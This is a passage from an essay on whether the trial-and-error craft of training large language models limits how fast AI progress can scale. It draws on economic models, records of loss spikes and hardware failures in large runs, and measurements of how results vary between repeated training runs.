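The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same company and year, Denain and Wu estimate that all computing other than final training runs was about nine times the computing for those runs. The two ratios probably count different things as training, but the gap still shows how little outsiders know about how computing is divided.

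If thinking can't fully replace experiments, there is a top speed for progress on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought illustrates this with a standard formula from economics:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$Y$ is the pace of progress, $K$ is the computing power for experiments and $L$ is the research effort, all set to 1 for today. $\rho$ describes how well $K$ and $L$ can replace each other, and a negative value means that progress needs both. In that case, if $K$ stays at 1 while $L$ grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ approaches 0 and $Y$ approaches $2^{-1/\rho}$.

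At $\rho = -0.4$, which is about what economists have measured in American manufacturing, unlimited brilliant researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. At $\rho = -0.2$, they could speed it up 32-fold. Forethought's best guess for AI research is between $-0.2$ and 0, partly because AI researchers can run small-scale experiments, which have no equivalent in a factory. Even the sixfold limit applies only to how fast models improve and doesn't limit how good they can get.

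### Changes that have to work together

For the second illustration, suppose that each change found in small experiments has a 0.9 chance of still helping at full scale, and that the changes succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them still help is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ for five changes and $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ for twenty.

The 0.12 chance that all twenty changes help is usually less serious than it looks, because on average 18 of them still help, and the developer loses little if the other two do nothing. It is alarming only if a single failed change can ruin the run.

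The assumption that the changes are independent is also doubtful. Changes interact, as Sculley and colleagues warned, and Clune (2019) expects the same in *AI-GAs* when developers combine many components. These interactions could make the true odds worse. But the changes may all depend on whether the small model represented the large one well. They would then tend to hold or fail together, and the chance that all twenty hold could approach 0.9. A sensible developer tests the whole combination on a model of intermediate size before the launch. If such tests raised the chance that each change holds to 0.99, the chance for all twenty would rise to 0.82.

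The calculation also leaves out good changes that developers wrongly reject. Josephson cites multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that offered little to the small models of 2019 but became important in large ones. An engineer could at least calculate the memory saving on paper, but a change that only helps large models learn better would be much easier to miss.

### What a failed run costs

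For the last illustration, let $C$ be the cost of a full-scale run, $p$ the chance that an attempt fails, and $f$ the fraction of the run that has passed when somebody notices. The developer starts again until an attempt succeeds. On average there are $p/(1-p)$ failures before the first success. Each failure costs $fC$ and the successful run costs $C$, so the expected total is

$$C\left(1 + \frac{fp}{1-p}\right).$$

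With $p = 0.5$, this comes to $2C$ if the team notices failures only at the end ($f = 1$), and $1.3C$ if it notices them 30% of the way through ($f = 0.3$). With $p = 0.9$, the figures are $10C$ and $3.7C$.

A developer who watches a run closely can tolerate many failures. Hugging Face lost only about a tenth of a run to the seed bug in SmolLM3. Restarting from a checkpoint, where possible, reduces the loss further. Faithful small-scale experiments lower $p$ before the first attempt. A team that understands why one attempt failed should also have better odds on the next, an effect the formula doesn't include.

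None of this helps much with a flaw that shows only in the finished model, such as a gap in the training data that leaves it unable to learn some skill later. For such a flaw, $f$ is 1, and every checkpoint may contain it. The team may also be unable to tell which of its choices caused the flaw, and then the next attempt would be almost as likely to fail. The limit would be most severe for a developer in this position whose small experiments had also been misleading.

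### Time as a separate limit

Spending more on computing power lets a developer run more experiments at once, but it doesn't always make each one finish sooner. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order. Splitting each step among more chips speeds it up only to a point. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this constraint the serial depth of an experiment. Shortening an experiment beyond that point takes technical advances such as faster chips.

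If the developer's full-scale run uses a tenth of the year's computing power and lasts three months, it occupies 40% of the chips during that time. The developer can do two such runs at once, but only four in a row fit into a year. Buying more chips would let it do more runs at once, but not more in a row.

Running trials in parallel prevents later trials from building on the results of earlier ones. Somebody who runs eight recipes at once learns which is best, but can't base the eighth on the results of the seventh. Parallel attempts still reduce the risk that none works. If each has an independent 50% chance of failure, running four at once lowers that risk to about 6%, using four times the resources but adding no delay.

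Training runs probably won't keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later, with better chips and algorithms. On recent trends, the longest runs would reach that length around 2027. This limit would cap the delay, but longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in scale since 2018, so growth would slow unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

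Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much training time would slow accelerating AI progress. In its central case, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Accounting for training time raises this to six, because developers use one doubling to halve the length of their training runs. If automation arrived suddenly, when runs still lasted 100 days, the process would take about three times as long as it would without retraining. In both cases, training time slows progress but doesn't stop it, provided developers can spread the work across their chips well enough to shorten the runs.

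Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly post-training a model they already have. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility but say it is unclear how much it can improve the model.

### Trial and error as something machines can do

The best reply to the argument is that trial and error is a form of search, which can scale very well when trials use few resources, are informative or can be automated. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the classic statement of confidence in search. Sutton finds that over 70 years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go or speech into programs, which helped for a while, until simpler methods with far more computing power overtook them. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand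 the game. Sutton concludes that machines should do the discovering instead of researchers.

Sutton's essay doesn't clearly support either side. Sutton says that building in human knowledge eventually "plateaus," which supports the idea that one kind of craft limits scaling. But he means the knowledge inside a system, not the way developers choose a learning rate. The success of search in chess also doesn't carry over easily to developers' trial and error, because a chess program can examine millions of positions a second, while the developer in the first illustration gets ten full-scale runs a year.

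Clune applies the idea to building AI. Most researchers follow what Clune calls the manual path, in which they discover the parts that intelligence might need and later combine them. Clune lists dozens of candidate parts, each with many variants, and thinks combining them would be extremely difficult. The alternative is an algorithm that learns the network's structure, the learning procedure and the training tasks together. By 2019, automated search had found image-recognition networks that beat the ones people had designed. Clune also cites evolution as proof that trial and error can produce intelligence, since it produced the human mind without any understanding.

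Clune concedes that evolution needed an unfathomable amount of computation. A search can also follow the wrong signal. Selecting bacteria for the best IQ scores could not breed intelligence, because they would all score zero. Rewarding engineers for faster ways to heat food would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Clune's remedy is to run many different searches at once and let a solution from one replace a stuck solution in another. Clune's group tried this with virtual robots on obstacle courses that the software kept varying, and robots from one course often did better on another than the robot that had got stuck there.

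An AI system that designs and launches experiments would save today's developers staff time, but the experiments would still need the same amount of compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-scale runs by the same factor, so, as Whitfill and Wu note, the ratio between the two doesn't change. Automated researchers would ease the limit if they chose more informative experiments, stopped hopeless ones early, or found improvements that need no large run, and Forethought expects them to do all three.

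### Chips, power and data

A developer who knew the perfect training recipe would still need chips, electricity and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments as one possible bottleneck, and data and computing power for training as others. The limits on data and training compute may be close. Epoch AI notes that companies spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and that continued scaling would require them to build even faster. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress past 2028.

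Shortages like these restrict how large a run can be. Dependence on trial and error would instead reduce what a run of a given size achieves, or increase the number of attempts it takes. A shortage can even leave room for more trials. If a power shortage kept full-scale runs from growing while chips became more efficient, each run would use a smaller share of a developer's yearly computing, so the developer could do more of them. By contrast, a developer that doubles both its stock of chips and the size of its runs can do no more full-scale trials than before.

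The results of the companies with the most resources should therefore show which limit applies. If the limit is chips or power, their larger runs should do about as well as the companies predicted from smaller ones, until they lack the chips or power for the next run. If the limit is craft, the larger runs should fall short of those predictions, or take more and more attempts, even with enough chips and power.

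## How much hand-tuning do the largest training runs need?

Several developers have published records of their large training runs, including how often engineers had to intervene. In many cases, an engineer only replaced a faulty machine and restarted the run from a checkpoint, without changing the training recipe. Changes to the recipe during a run matter more to the argument that scaling has a limit, because they mean that earlier experiments had left something important unsettled.

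### Three runs from 2022

Meta built OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, to match OpenAI's GPT-3. To avoid instability, the team mostly copied GPT-3's published settings and left out some kinds of text that had caused trouble in a much smaller test model. The run still needed a lot of attention. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. They estimate that software restarted the run at least 70 more times, and they swapped out over 100 machines.

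The loss also diverged repeatedly. The engineers usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. Early in the run they lowered the cap on the size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. At one point they switched to a simpler optimizer, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back. The learning-rate schedule they published includes the unplanned changes they made during the run. This improvised process still produced a model that roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard tests and did worse on three.

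Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the text that had triggered it.

BLOOM, an open model trained the same year and almost exactly the size of OPT-175B, had only one loss spike and recovered from it quickly. One or two chips failed each week. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the run needed less human intervention than comparable projects, and gives OPT as the comparison. Two models of nearly the same size, trained in the same year, needed very different amounts of hand-tuning, which is hard to explain if scale alone makes training difficult.

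### Hardware failures

In a large training run, one failed chip can stop thousands, because each chip processes part of the batch and none can start the next step until all have finished. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips, with hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare machines in addition to the sixty in use, so that they could swap one in and relaunch from the latest checkpoint.

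Meta's Llama 3 run was far larger, with 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78% of the unexpected ones. Even so, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so it lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average.

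Chips apparently became more reliable between OPT and Llama 3. OPT restarted about 105 times in two months on 992 chips, or once for every 570 days of work by a single chip. For Llama 3, the figure is about 2,100 days, though the teams may have counted differently. At OPT's rate, Llama 3's run on 16,384 chips would have stopped about every 50 minutes. The greater reliability helped make a larger run possible, but Llama 3 still stopped more often than OPT because it used many more chips.

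Recovery has also become more automatic. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted runs by hand because the software couldn't. In Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, Yi Tay, who trained models at the start-up Reka, described the kind of people who "crawl out of bed at 4am to restart the job." By contrast, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the Chinese company ByteDance, using an automated recovery system, kept 97% of its training time productive over three months on 9,600 chips. Hardware failures are expensive, but engineers can count them and write software to handle them, so they are weak evidence for a limit that comes from craft.

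### GPT-4.5 and a team of five to ten

OpenAI described a harder kind of problem in a recorded discussion, published in April 2025, with members of the team behind GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said they could not have trained it with exactly the same software as GPT-4. The run needed more chips than any one cluster had, so the team spread it over several. They did several very large test runs first and still met unforeseen problems. At one stage the projected finishing date was about two years away, and they brought it forward by fixing problems while the model trained.

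One fault made the GPT-4.5 training run crash about once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough that a busy team could have ignored it. The engineers traced it to torch.sum, the function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, the software library that most AI developers use. OpenAI mostly used other code for such operations and used PyTorch's only in unusual cases. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* describes the bug as rare but consistent across the run. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, it also led to silent errors, meaning wrong results without a warning. A short test could easily have ended before anyone noticed such a fault.

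In the same discussion, the team estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, which had originally taken hundreds. Hugging Face similarly estimates in its playbook that two or three people could probably pretrain an open model like Llama 3 today, given enough computing power. Both estimates assume access to software and data that many other people have built, and neither is based on an actual attempt.

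GPT-4 became easy to retrain because the problems involved have already been solved, and the software now contains most of the solutions. GPT-4.5 remained hard because a team at the frontier uses the effort it saves on old problems to attempt something larger, on more chips and often with a new design, and meets problems that nobody has seen before. So the work needed for any given model can keep falling while the work needed for the largest one stays the same or grows.

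Hand-tuning would limit scaling if new problems multiplied faster than teams learned to solve them. GPT-4.5 gives some reason for concern. Tootoonchian said that, with the earlier system, the run was at the edge of what the team could keep up with, and that another tenfold increase would require a system that tolerates faults with less human attention. But he expected engineers to build such a system.

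### Why the loss spikes

Spikes worry developers more than broken chips do, because the cause is often unclear. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates one possible cause with a model that has just two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose product should equal a target $y$. A suitable loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - y)^2.$$

If the target is 1, the parameters (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both fit it perfectly. They lie on the floor of the same valley, but the walls are steeper at (4, 0.25). On the floor, the curvature across the valley is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 at the first point and about 16 at the second.

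As in the one-parameter example earlier, training overshoots wherever the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. A model that starts in the steep part of the valley therefore bounces between the walls, and the loss rises sharply. But the bouncing moves the parameters along the valley to a flatter part, where the same learning rate is safe and the loss falls again. With a learning rate of 0.95, the loss in the example rises tenfold within two steps, and the model then settles at a curvature of 2.01, just below the threshold of 2.11.

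Nobody has established whether spikes in large runs work this way, and some have simpler explanations. Adam, the optimizer mentioned earlier, scales its steps using a running average of recent squared gradients. When developers increase the batch size and learning rate during a run, that average takes a while to adjust, so Adam's first few steps after the change are too large. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two spikes right at the start of the Mellum2 model's training. The team traced them to faulty text, such as a passage that repeated one token throughout.

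Bad text is only part of the cause, however. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, reports that spikes typically come from the combination of a particular batch and a particular state of the optimizer. Narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, while wide ones can reduce benchmark scores almost to the level of random guessing. The Ling team's software skips the update that caused a spike and puts the text back into the training data at random to be tried again later.

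The flagship run in *K2-Horizon* shows that a loss spike can recur even after repeated restarts. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software restarted the run from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. Of the next attempts, six got as far as step 199,538, and five of those spiked there. The spikes stopped only when the run went back to step 196,000 and reached the same point with slightly different parameters.

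The problem soon returned around step 200,520, where the software restarted the run from one checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback of about 500 steps got it through. This was trial and error in the middle of a full-scale run. The team could have programmed a limit on such restarts but chose not to, because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back.

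The team counted the rollbacks for all six of its models, where a rollback means going back further than the latest checkpoint:

| Parameters (billions) | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per trillion tokens | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 3 | 0.6 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 | 21.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 453 |
| 7 | 21.9 | 43 | 2.0 | 22,124 |
| 32 | 21.9 | 13 | 0.6 | 2,747 |
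| 36 | 21.9 | 5 | 0.2 | 2,072 |
| 375 | 15.1 | 40 | 2.6 | 4,217 |

The largest model spiked most often, but the 7-billion-parameter model came close, even though three others with the same data and most of the same recipe trained smoothly. Six models are too few to separate the effect of size from bad luck. The learning rate may matter too. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the team's previous model had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of training, while the learning rate gradually fell. The team kept the learning rate at its peak for most of the newer models, and their spikes continued until late in the run. The team suspects that the constant rate is the reason.

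The flagship's 40 rollbacks wasted at most about 36% as many steps as the whole run contained, and probably far fewer. That upper bound assumes every rollback was as deep as the deepest in its phase of training. An extra 36% would be noticeable, but proportionally less than SmolLM3's experiments and debugging added to its own run.

### Keeping attention scores in bounds

Developers also try to prevent instability. One common technique works on attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query $q$ and a key $k$. It scores an earlier token by comparing the current token's query with the earlier token's key:

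$$\text{score} = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of each list. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. If there are two earlier tokens with scores of 2 and 1, they get weights of about 73% and 27%.

Now suppose that training gradually makes all queries and keys five times larger. The scores become 50 and 25, and the weight on the second token drops to about one in 70 billion. That token now has almost no effect on the output, and almost no gradient remains to correct its weight. Growing attention scores are a known cause of instability, which researchers have reproduced in small models.

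The remedy, query-key normalisation, rescales each query and key before the comparison. For a query it computes

$$\hat{q} = \frac{q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i q_i^2}},$$

which means squaring the entries, averaging the squares, taking the square root and dividing the query by the result. If every entry becomes five times larger, so does the divisor, and $\hat{q}$ stays the same. After this step no score can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 11 for the typical value $d = 128$. Many models then multiply by a learned factor, which can raise the ceiling, but the scores no longer grow just because the queries and keys do.

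The open model Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, uses this technique. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, say they adopted it mainly for stability, because their optimizer tended to make attention scores grow out of control. The technique shows how theory can be useful on a small scale, since anyone can calculate the ceiling on those scores without knowing why language models work. But it controls only one source of instability, and Trinity Large had another.

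### Fixes that work before anyone can explain them

Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few small subnetworks, or experts. This takes much less computing power than running the whole network, but the router has to spread the work across the experts. The team's first few runs looked normal for a while. Then the router sent more and more tokens to a few experts, and the loss stopped falling.

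The engineers tried several targeted changes, such as lowering the learning rate. Each helped temporarily, and then the same failure came back. Short of time, they applied six changes at once, including a new way of balancing the experts that they had tested only briefly at very small scale. The run became stable. A bug had switched off one of the six, so the team had to add it during training, at a hundredth of the planned strength. Sirovatka and colleagues never ran the experiments that would show which changes mattered.

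DeepSeek had similar trouble with DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollbacks stopped the spikes only temporarily. The engineers noticed that spikes always came with extreme values in the experts, and that the router seemed to make those values worse.

DeepSeek found two remedies for spikes during training. One cuts off extreme values, for instance by keeping certain numbers between −10 and 10. The other has the router choose using a slightly older copy of the parameters, so that the router and the rest of the network don't react to each other at every step. This slows training by about 20% while it is on, so the software switches it on only after a spike and later switches it off. DeepSeek says it is still an open question why the remedies work.

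*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes the same sort of cut-off, which the team added partway through training after seeing obvious spikes. It also traces many spikes to rounding, since some parts of the model need more precise arithmetic than others. It reports that the team never had to roll back the run or lower its learning rate. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single spike in the entire training run of another mixture-of-experts model, and credits detailed monitoring that caught problems early.

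So hand-tuning has not fallen steadily. BLOOM's training run was already smooth in 2022, while K2-Horizon's flagship needed 40 rollbacks and its developers published their account in the same month as *InfiX-V1*. But teams now respond to problems differently. OPT's engineers watched the run and lowered the learning rate themselves, whereas DeepSeek's software detects a spike, rolls the run back and applies the remedy. Teams also copy each other's fixes. A craft can scale this way without a theory, because a trick found during one difficult run becomes part of other teams' software. New designs then bring new failures, as mixtures of experts did, and people still have to fix those.

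### Changing one thing at a time, or everything at once

Hugging Face's step-by-step ablations follow the rule "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." But the company also warns that promising small-scale results sometimes fail at full scale. Findings from one project may not carry over to another either, as with the advice about computer code that hurt SmolLM3's English scores. Small tests can also miss bugs entirely. The team had to restart SmolLM3 because of the seed bug, which no test on a model that fitted on one chip could have exposed.

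Trinity's developers had trained two smaller models, with 6 and 26 billion parameters, partly to check the recipe for the large one. Both used a standard method for balancing the experts and trained without a loss spike, but the large model was unstable with that method. In preliminary tests, another version of the method balanced the experts better at first but became unstable later, so a team that stopped testing early would have picked the wrong version.

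Some researchers skip most of this testing. Jason Wei, writing about his time at OpenAI, calls this a "yolo run" ("you only live once"). The researcher builds an ambitious new model all at once and chooses its settings mostly by intuition. One bad hyperparameter can ruin the attempt, but Wei says he has several times seen someone succeed on the first or second try and produce a leading model. He attributes this to long experience, deep understanding and perhaps "a little bit of divine benevolence."

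Reka had to work this way. According to Latent Space, it had 20 employees, fewer than five of them on pretraining, and about $60 million. Tay explains that a large company would test ideas on models of perhaps 1, 8, 64 and 300 billion parameters, taking the best ideas from each size to the next. Reka could afford only a few small, short tests and had to change many things at once. Its largest model still ranked seventh on a popular leaderboard in 2024.

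Relying on intuition in this way is probably the purest form of craft in AI development, and it is hard to scale. Wei thinks researchers who can do it are worth ten to a hundred ordinary ones, which suggests that there are few of them, and he can't explain how they do it. Their intuition also depends on earlier experience. Tay had helped to lead work on Google's PaLM 2 before joining Reka, so he could draw on experience gained on a much larger budget.

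Other teams also learn less from a yolo run. Because Trinity's engineers changed six things together, another team can copy all six but can't tell which ones it needs. To find out, Trinity's engineers would have had to repeat the run at least six more times, leaving out one change each time and waiting long enough for the failure to appear. Testing one change at a time takes a team longer, but the field may progress faster because other teams learn which changes matter.

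### The runs that nobody reports

All of these accounts come from developers who ended up with a model worth describing. Hugging Face complains that technical reports show only what worked, with "a bit of rosy retrospection." Complete logbooks are rare, and *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) cites OPT's as its example. Wei and Tay describe yolo runs that succeeded, but neither says how many failed.

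A published report can make a training run look smoother than it was. Sirovatka and colleagues state in their summary that all three Trinity models finished "with zero loss spikes." That may well be true of the completed runs, but it leaves out earlier attempts that collapsed, which they describe near the end of the report. Teams also define spikes differently. The *K2-Horizon* team counted any step where the loss rose far enough above its recent level, and half of the spikes it counted on the flagship model in the first phase of training lasted four steps or fewer. Another team might not have reported spikes that short.

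Unusually, the same team also counted spikes on stretches of training that it later discarded. In the first phase of the flagship run, it found 83 spikes on the path that led to the finished model and 184 on discarded stretches. A description of only the successful path would have included less than a third of the spikes.

The published record is therefore good evidence that developers can train very large models despite frequent trouble, but it doesn't reliably show how often they fail. Companies have little reason to report on runs they abandon, and those with the largest runs publish the least. So outsiders don't know how likely an attempt is to fail for the largest runs, which matter most to the argument. The earlier estimate of restart costs depends on that probability.

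## How much do results differ when the same training run is repeated?

Repeating a training run directly shows how much of the result came from luck. No developer has published repeats of its largest runs, which cost too much to repeat, so the evidence comes from smaller models. Luck matters for scaling because a developer who can afford only one full-scale run may get a bad model from a recipe that sometimes gives a good one. If small-scale experiments also vary a lot, the developer may have picked the recipe because of a lucky run.

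### Where the differences come from

Two runs of the same training recipe can differ in their starting parameters and in the order of their data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used separate random seeds for the two so that they could measure each effect. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, five times with both seeds changing and five times with each changing alone. The standard deviation of the final loss, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, was 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed.

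If the two effects added up, the spread with both changing would be $\sqrt{0.0076^2 + 0.0072^2} \approx 0.0105$. The measured figure is lower, and varying either source alone gave nearly the full spread. Five runs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a far larger experiment on fine-tuning gave a similar result. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with every combination of 25 sets of starting weights for its last layer and 25 data orders. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Fixing the starting weights lowered this only to 5.8, and fixing the data order only to 5.9. The variation came mostly from how the weights and data order combined, so a developer couldn't remove much of it by fixing just one of them.

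This makes sense if training amplifies small differences, since a slight change early on alters every gradient after it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of instability was enough to cause most of the variation in the final loss. The source of the first difference, which can be the arithmetic, then hardly matters.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Training chips keep more digits but have the same problem. They split long sums into pieces and work on them at the same time, and in some operations they add each piece whenever it is ready. The order can therefore change between two runs with the same seed.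 Using a different number of chips also regroups the sums. Rahimi and Recht's two examples from 2017 were of this kind.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked an already trained Qwen model the same question 1,000 times. The model was set to choose the most likely next token every time, yet it produced 80 different answers. The company traced the variation mainly to how servers process several requests together. The number of requests in the group changes how the software splits its sums, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. After the company rewrote the relevant operations, all 1,000 answers matched. This cause matters less in training, where the batch size is normally fixed, but the result shows that engineers can remove this kind of randomness if they accept slower software.

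### Identical runs and similar runs

Training can be repeatable in two senses. A bit-identical repeat ends with exactly the same parameters, which requires the same random seed, software and arrangement of chips, and a fixed order for every sum. A statistically similar repeat ends with different parameters, but its loss and test scores fall within a narrow range.

Bit-identical repeats help engineers find bugs because they can replay the exact step that failed. This is especially useful for a fault that appears once in a thousand steps, like the one in GPT-4.5's training. Scaling doesn't require such repeats, because moving to a larger model changes the parameters, the data and usually the chips, so there is no earlier run to match exactly. Developers need repeated runs to be statistically similar, with differences small enough that they can distinguish good recipes from bad ones in experiments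 and reasonably take the risk of a full-scale run.

Exact repetition can even be a disadvantage. If each restart of *K2-Horizon*'s flagship had used the same data and repeated the arithmetic exactly, it would have hit the same spike.

### Repeated pretraining runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest set of repeated training runs with public checkpoints, though its models are small by current standards. It compares 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same code, hyperparameters and 300-billion-token collection of English text, and differed only in their random seeds. On tests where the models could do better than guessing, scores were mostly consistent among runs of the same size. Only two runs, both with 410 million parameters, were more than two standard deviations from the average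 for their size, and they were also the only two with loss spikes.

Two of the 50 runs were bad, and both were among the ten largest models. A true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56% could plausibly produce two bad runs in ten, so there is too little data to tell whether bad runs become more common as models grow.

The two bad runs did give some warning. The team tracked simple statistics of the parameters, such as their overall size and spread, and saw the two runs leave the usual path long before their scores fell. Patterns fitted to most of the smaller sizes also singled out these two runs. However, the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final score reliably, by which time a developer would have paid for 84% of the run. Put into the earlier formula for restarts, with a fifth of attempts failing, that gives an expected cost of

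$$C\left(1 + \frac{0.84 \times 0.2}{0.8}\right) = 1.21\,C.$$

An extra 21% is annoying, but nobody would abandon a project over it.

The models that trained normally were less alike than their scores suggest. van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Models of the same size ended up with a kappa of about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, $p_e$ is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of questions. Two models with the same score can therefore give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

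Kim and colleagues made use of such differences by averaging the predictions of separately trained 300-million-parameter models. Three models together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained by the same method, evidently because each had learned something the others had not.

Their runs barely differed in loss, with a standard deviation of 0.0082, or about 0.2% of the loss. They estimated that averaging ever more models would lower the best achievable loss from 3.43 to 3.34, which is eleven times the standard deviation, so noise of this size can't hide a big advance. But the figure may not carry over to ordinary pretraining. They were studying what to do when text runs out, so their model had more parameters than it had tokens of text and went through the same text 16 times.

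For models above a billion parameters, the evidence is mostly test scores. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text during training. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters, this raised the average score on ten tests from 55.7 to 56.7. They didn't have the resources to repeat whole runs, so they took the model trained without web addresses at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The three averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

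The three runs shared their starting parameters and nine-tenths of their training, so they probably differ less than three independent runs would, which makes a gain of one point look larger by comparison. The method also helped at three other model sizes and on two other datasets, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points, and this is better evidence that it works. The gain of 0.2 points at the smallest size would mean little by itself.

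In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) did repeat full runs, training a model with 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. They were testing a short warm-up on artificial strings of nested brackets before ordinary pretraining. Without the warm-up, three runs with different random seeds gave average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. This range of 0.5 points is two and a half times as wide as the one Gao and colleagues measured, even though each score already averages ten tests and six checkpoints. The warm-up still clearly helped, raising the scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

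Why the warm-up worked was harder to establish. Earlier researchers had proposed that brackets teach the model something like grammar. On a grammar test, the three models trained without the warm-up differed by up to 1.6 points, and the warm-up changed the score by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9. Yamaguchi and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the warm-up helps the model retrieve earlier text, but in this setting retrieval improved in only two of the three seeds. Their evidence comes from other data and warm-up tasks. A team can therefore measure an improvement and keep it long before explaining it, partly because of noise between runs.

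*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), a study of model designs, reports the most worrying figures. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a size common in academic work, changing the random seed moved scores by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and up to 9 points on FDA, a test of finding information in documents. Changing only the starting parameters moved scores just as much. Allen-Zhu notes that researchers often report gains of about 2 points at this scale, which is less than the seed alone can change a score on either test.

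### Why the loss is steadier than test scores

Allen-Zhu's figures conflict with the others less than they seem to. They are ranges on single tests, while the steadier figures are averages over ten tests, which cancels much of the noise. In the three runs that Gao and colleagues finished separately, individual tests had standard deviations of up to 0.9 points. If the ten tests varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, close to the 0.1 that Gao and colleagues measured. A range also tends to widen as researchers add runs. With normally distributed results, the expected gap between the best and worst is about 1.7 standard deviations for three runs and 3.1 for ten.

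Even a single test is usually noisier than the loss, because it counts answers as right or wrong. Suppose the model from one run gives the correct answer a probability of 34% and the best wrong answer 33%, and in a second run the two figures swap. The loss on the correct answer rises by only $\ln(0.34/0.33) \approx 0.03$, but the second model gets the question wrong. The loss also averages over a huge number of tokens, whereas a test may have a few hundred or a few thousand questions.

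Two equally good models can get different scores by chance. Suppose they take a test of 1,000 questions, and on 200 of them only one model is right. If each of those 200 is equally likely to favour either model, the difference in their totals has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ questions, or about 1.4 percentage points.

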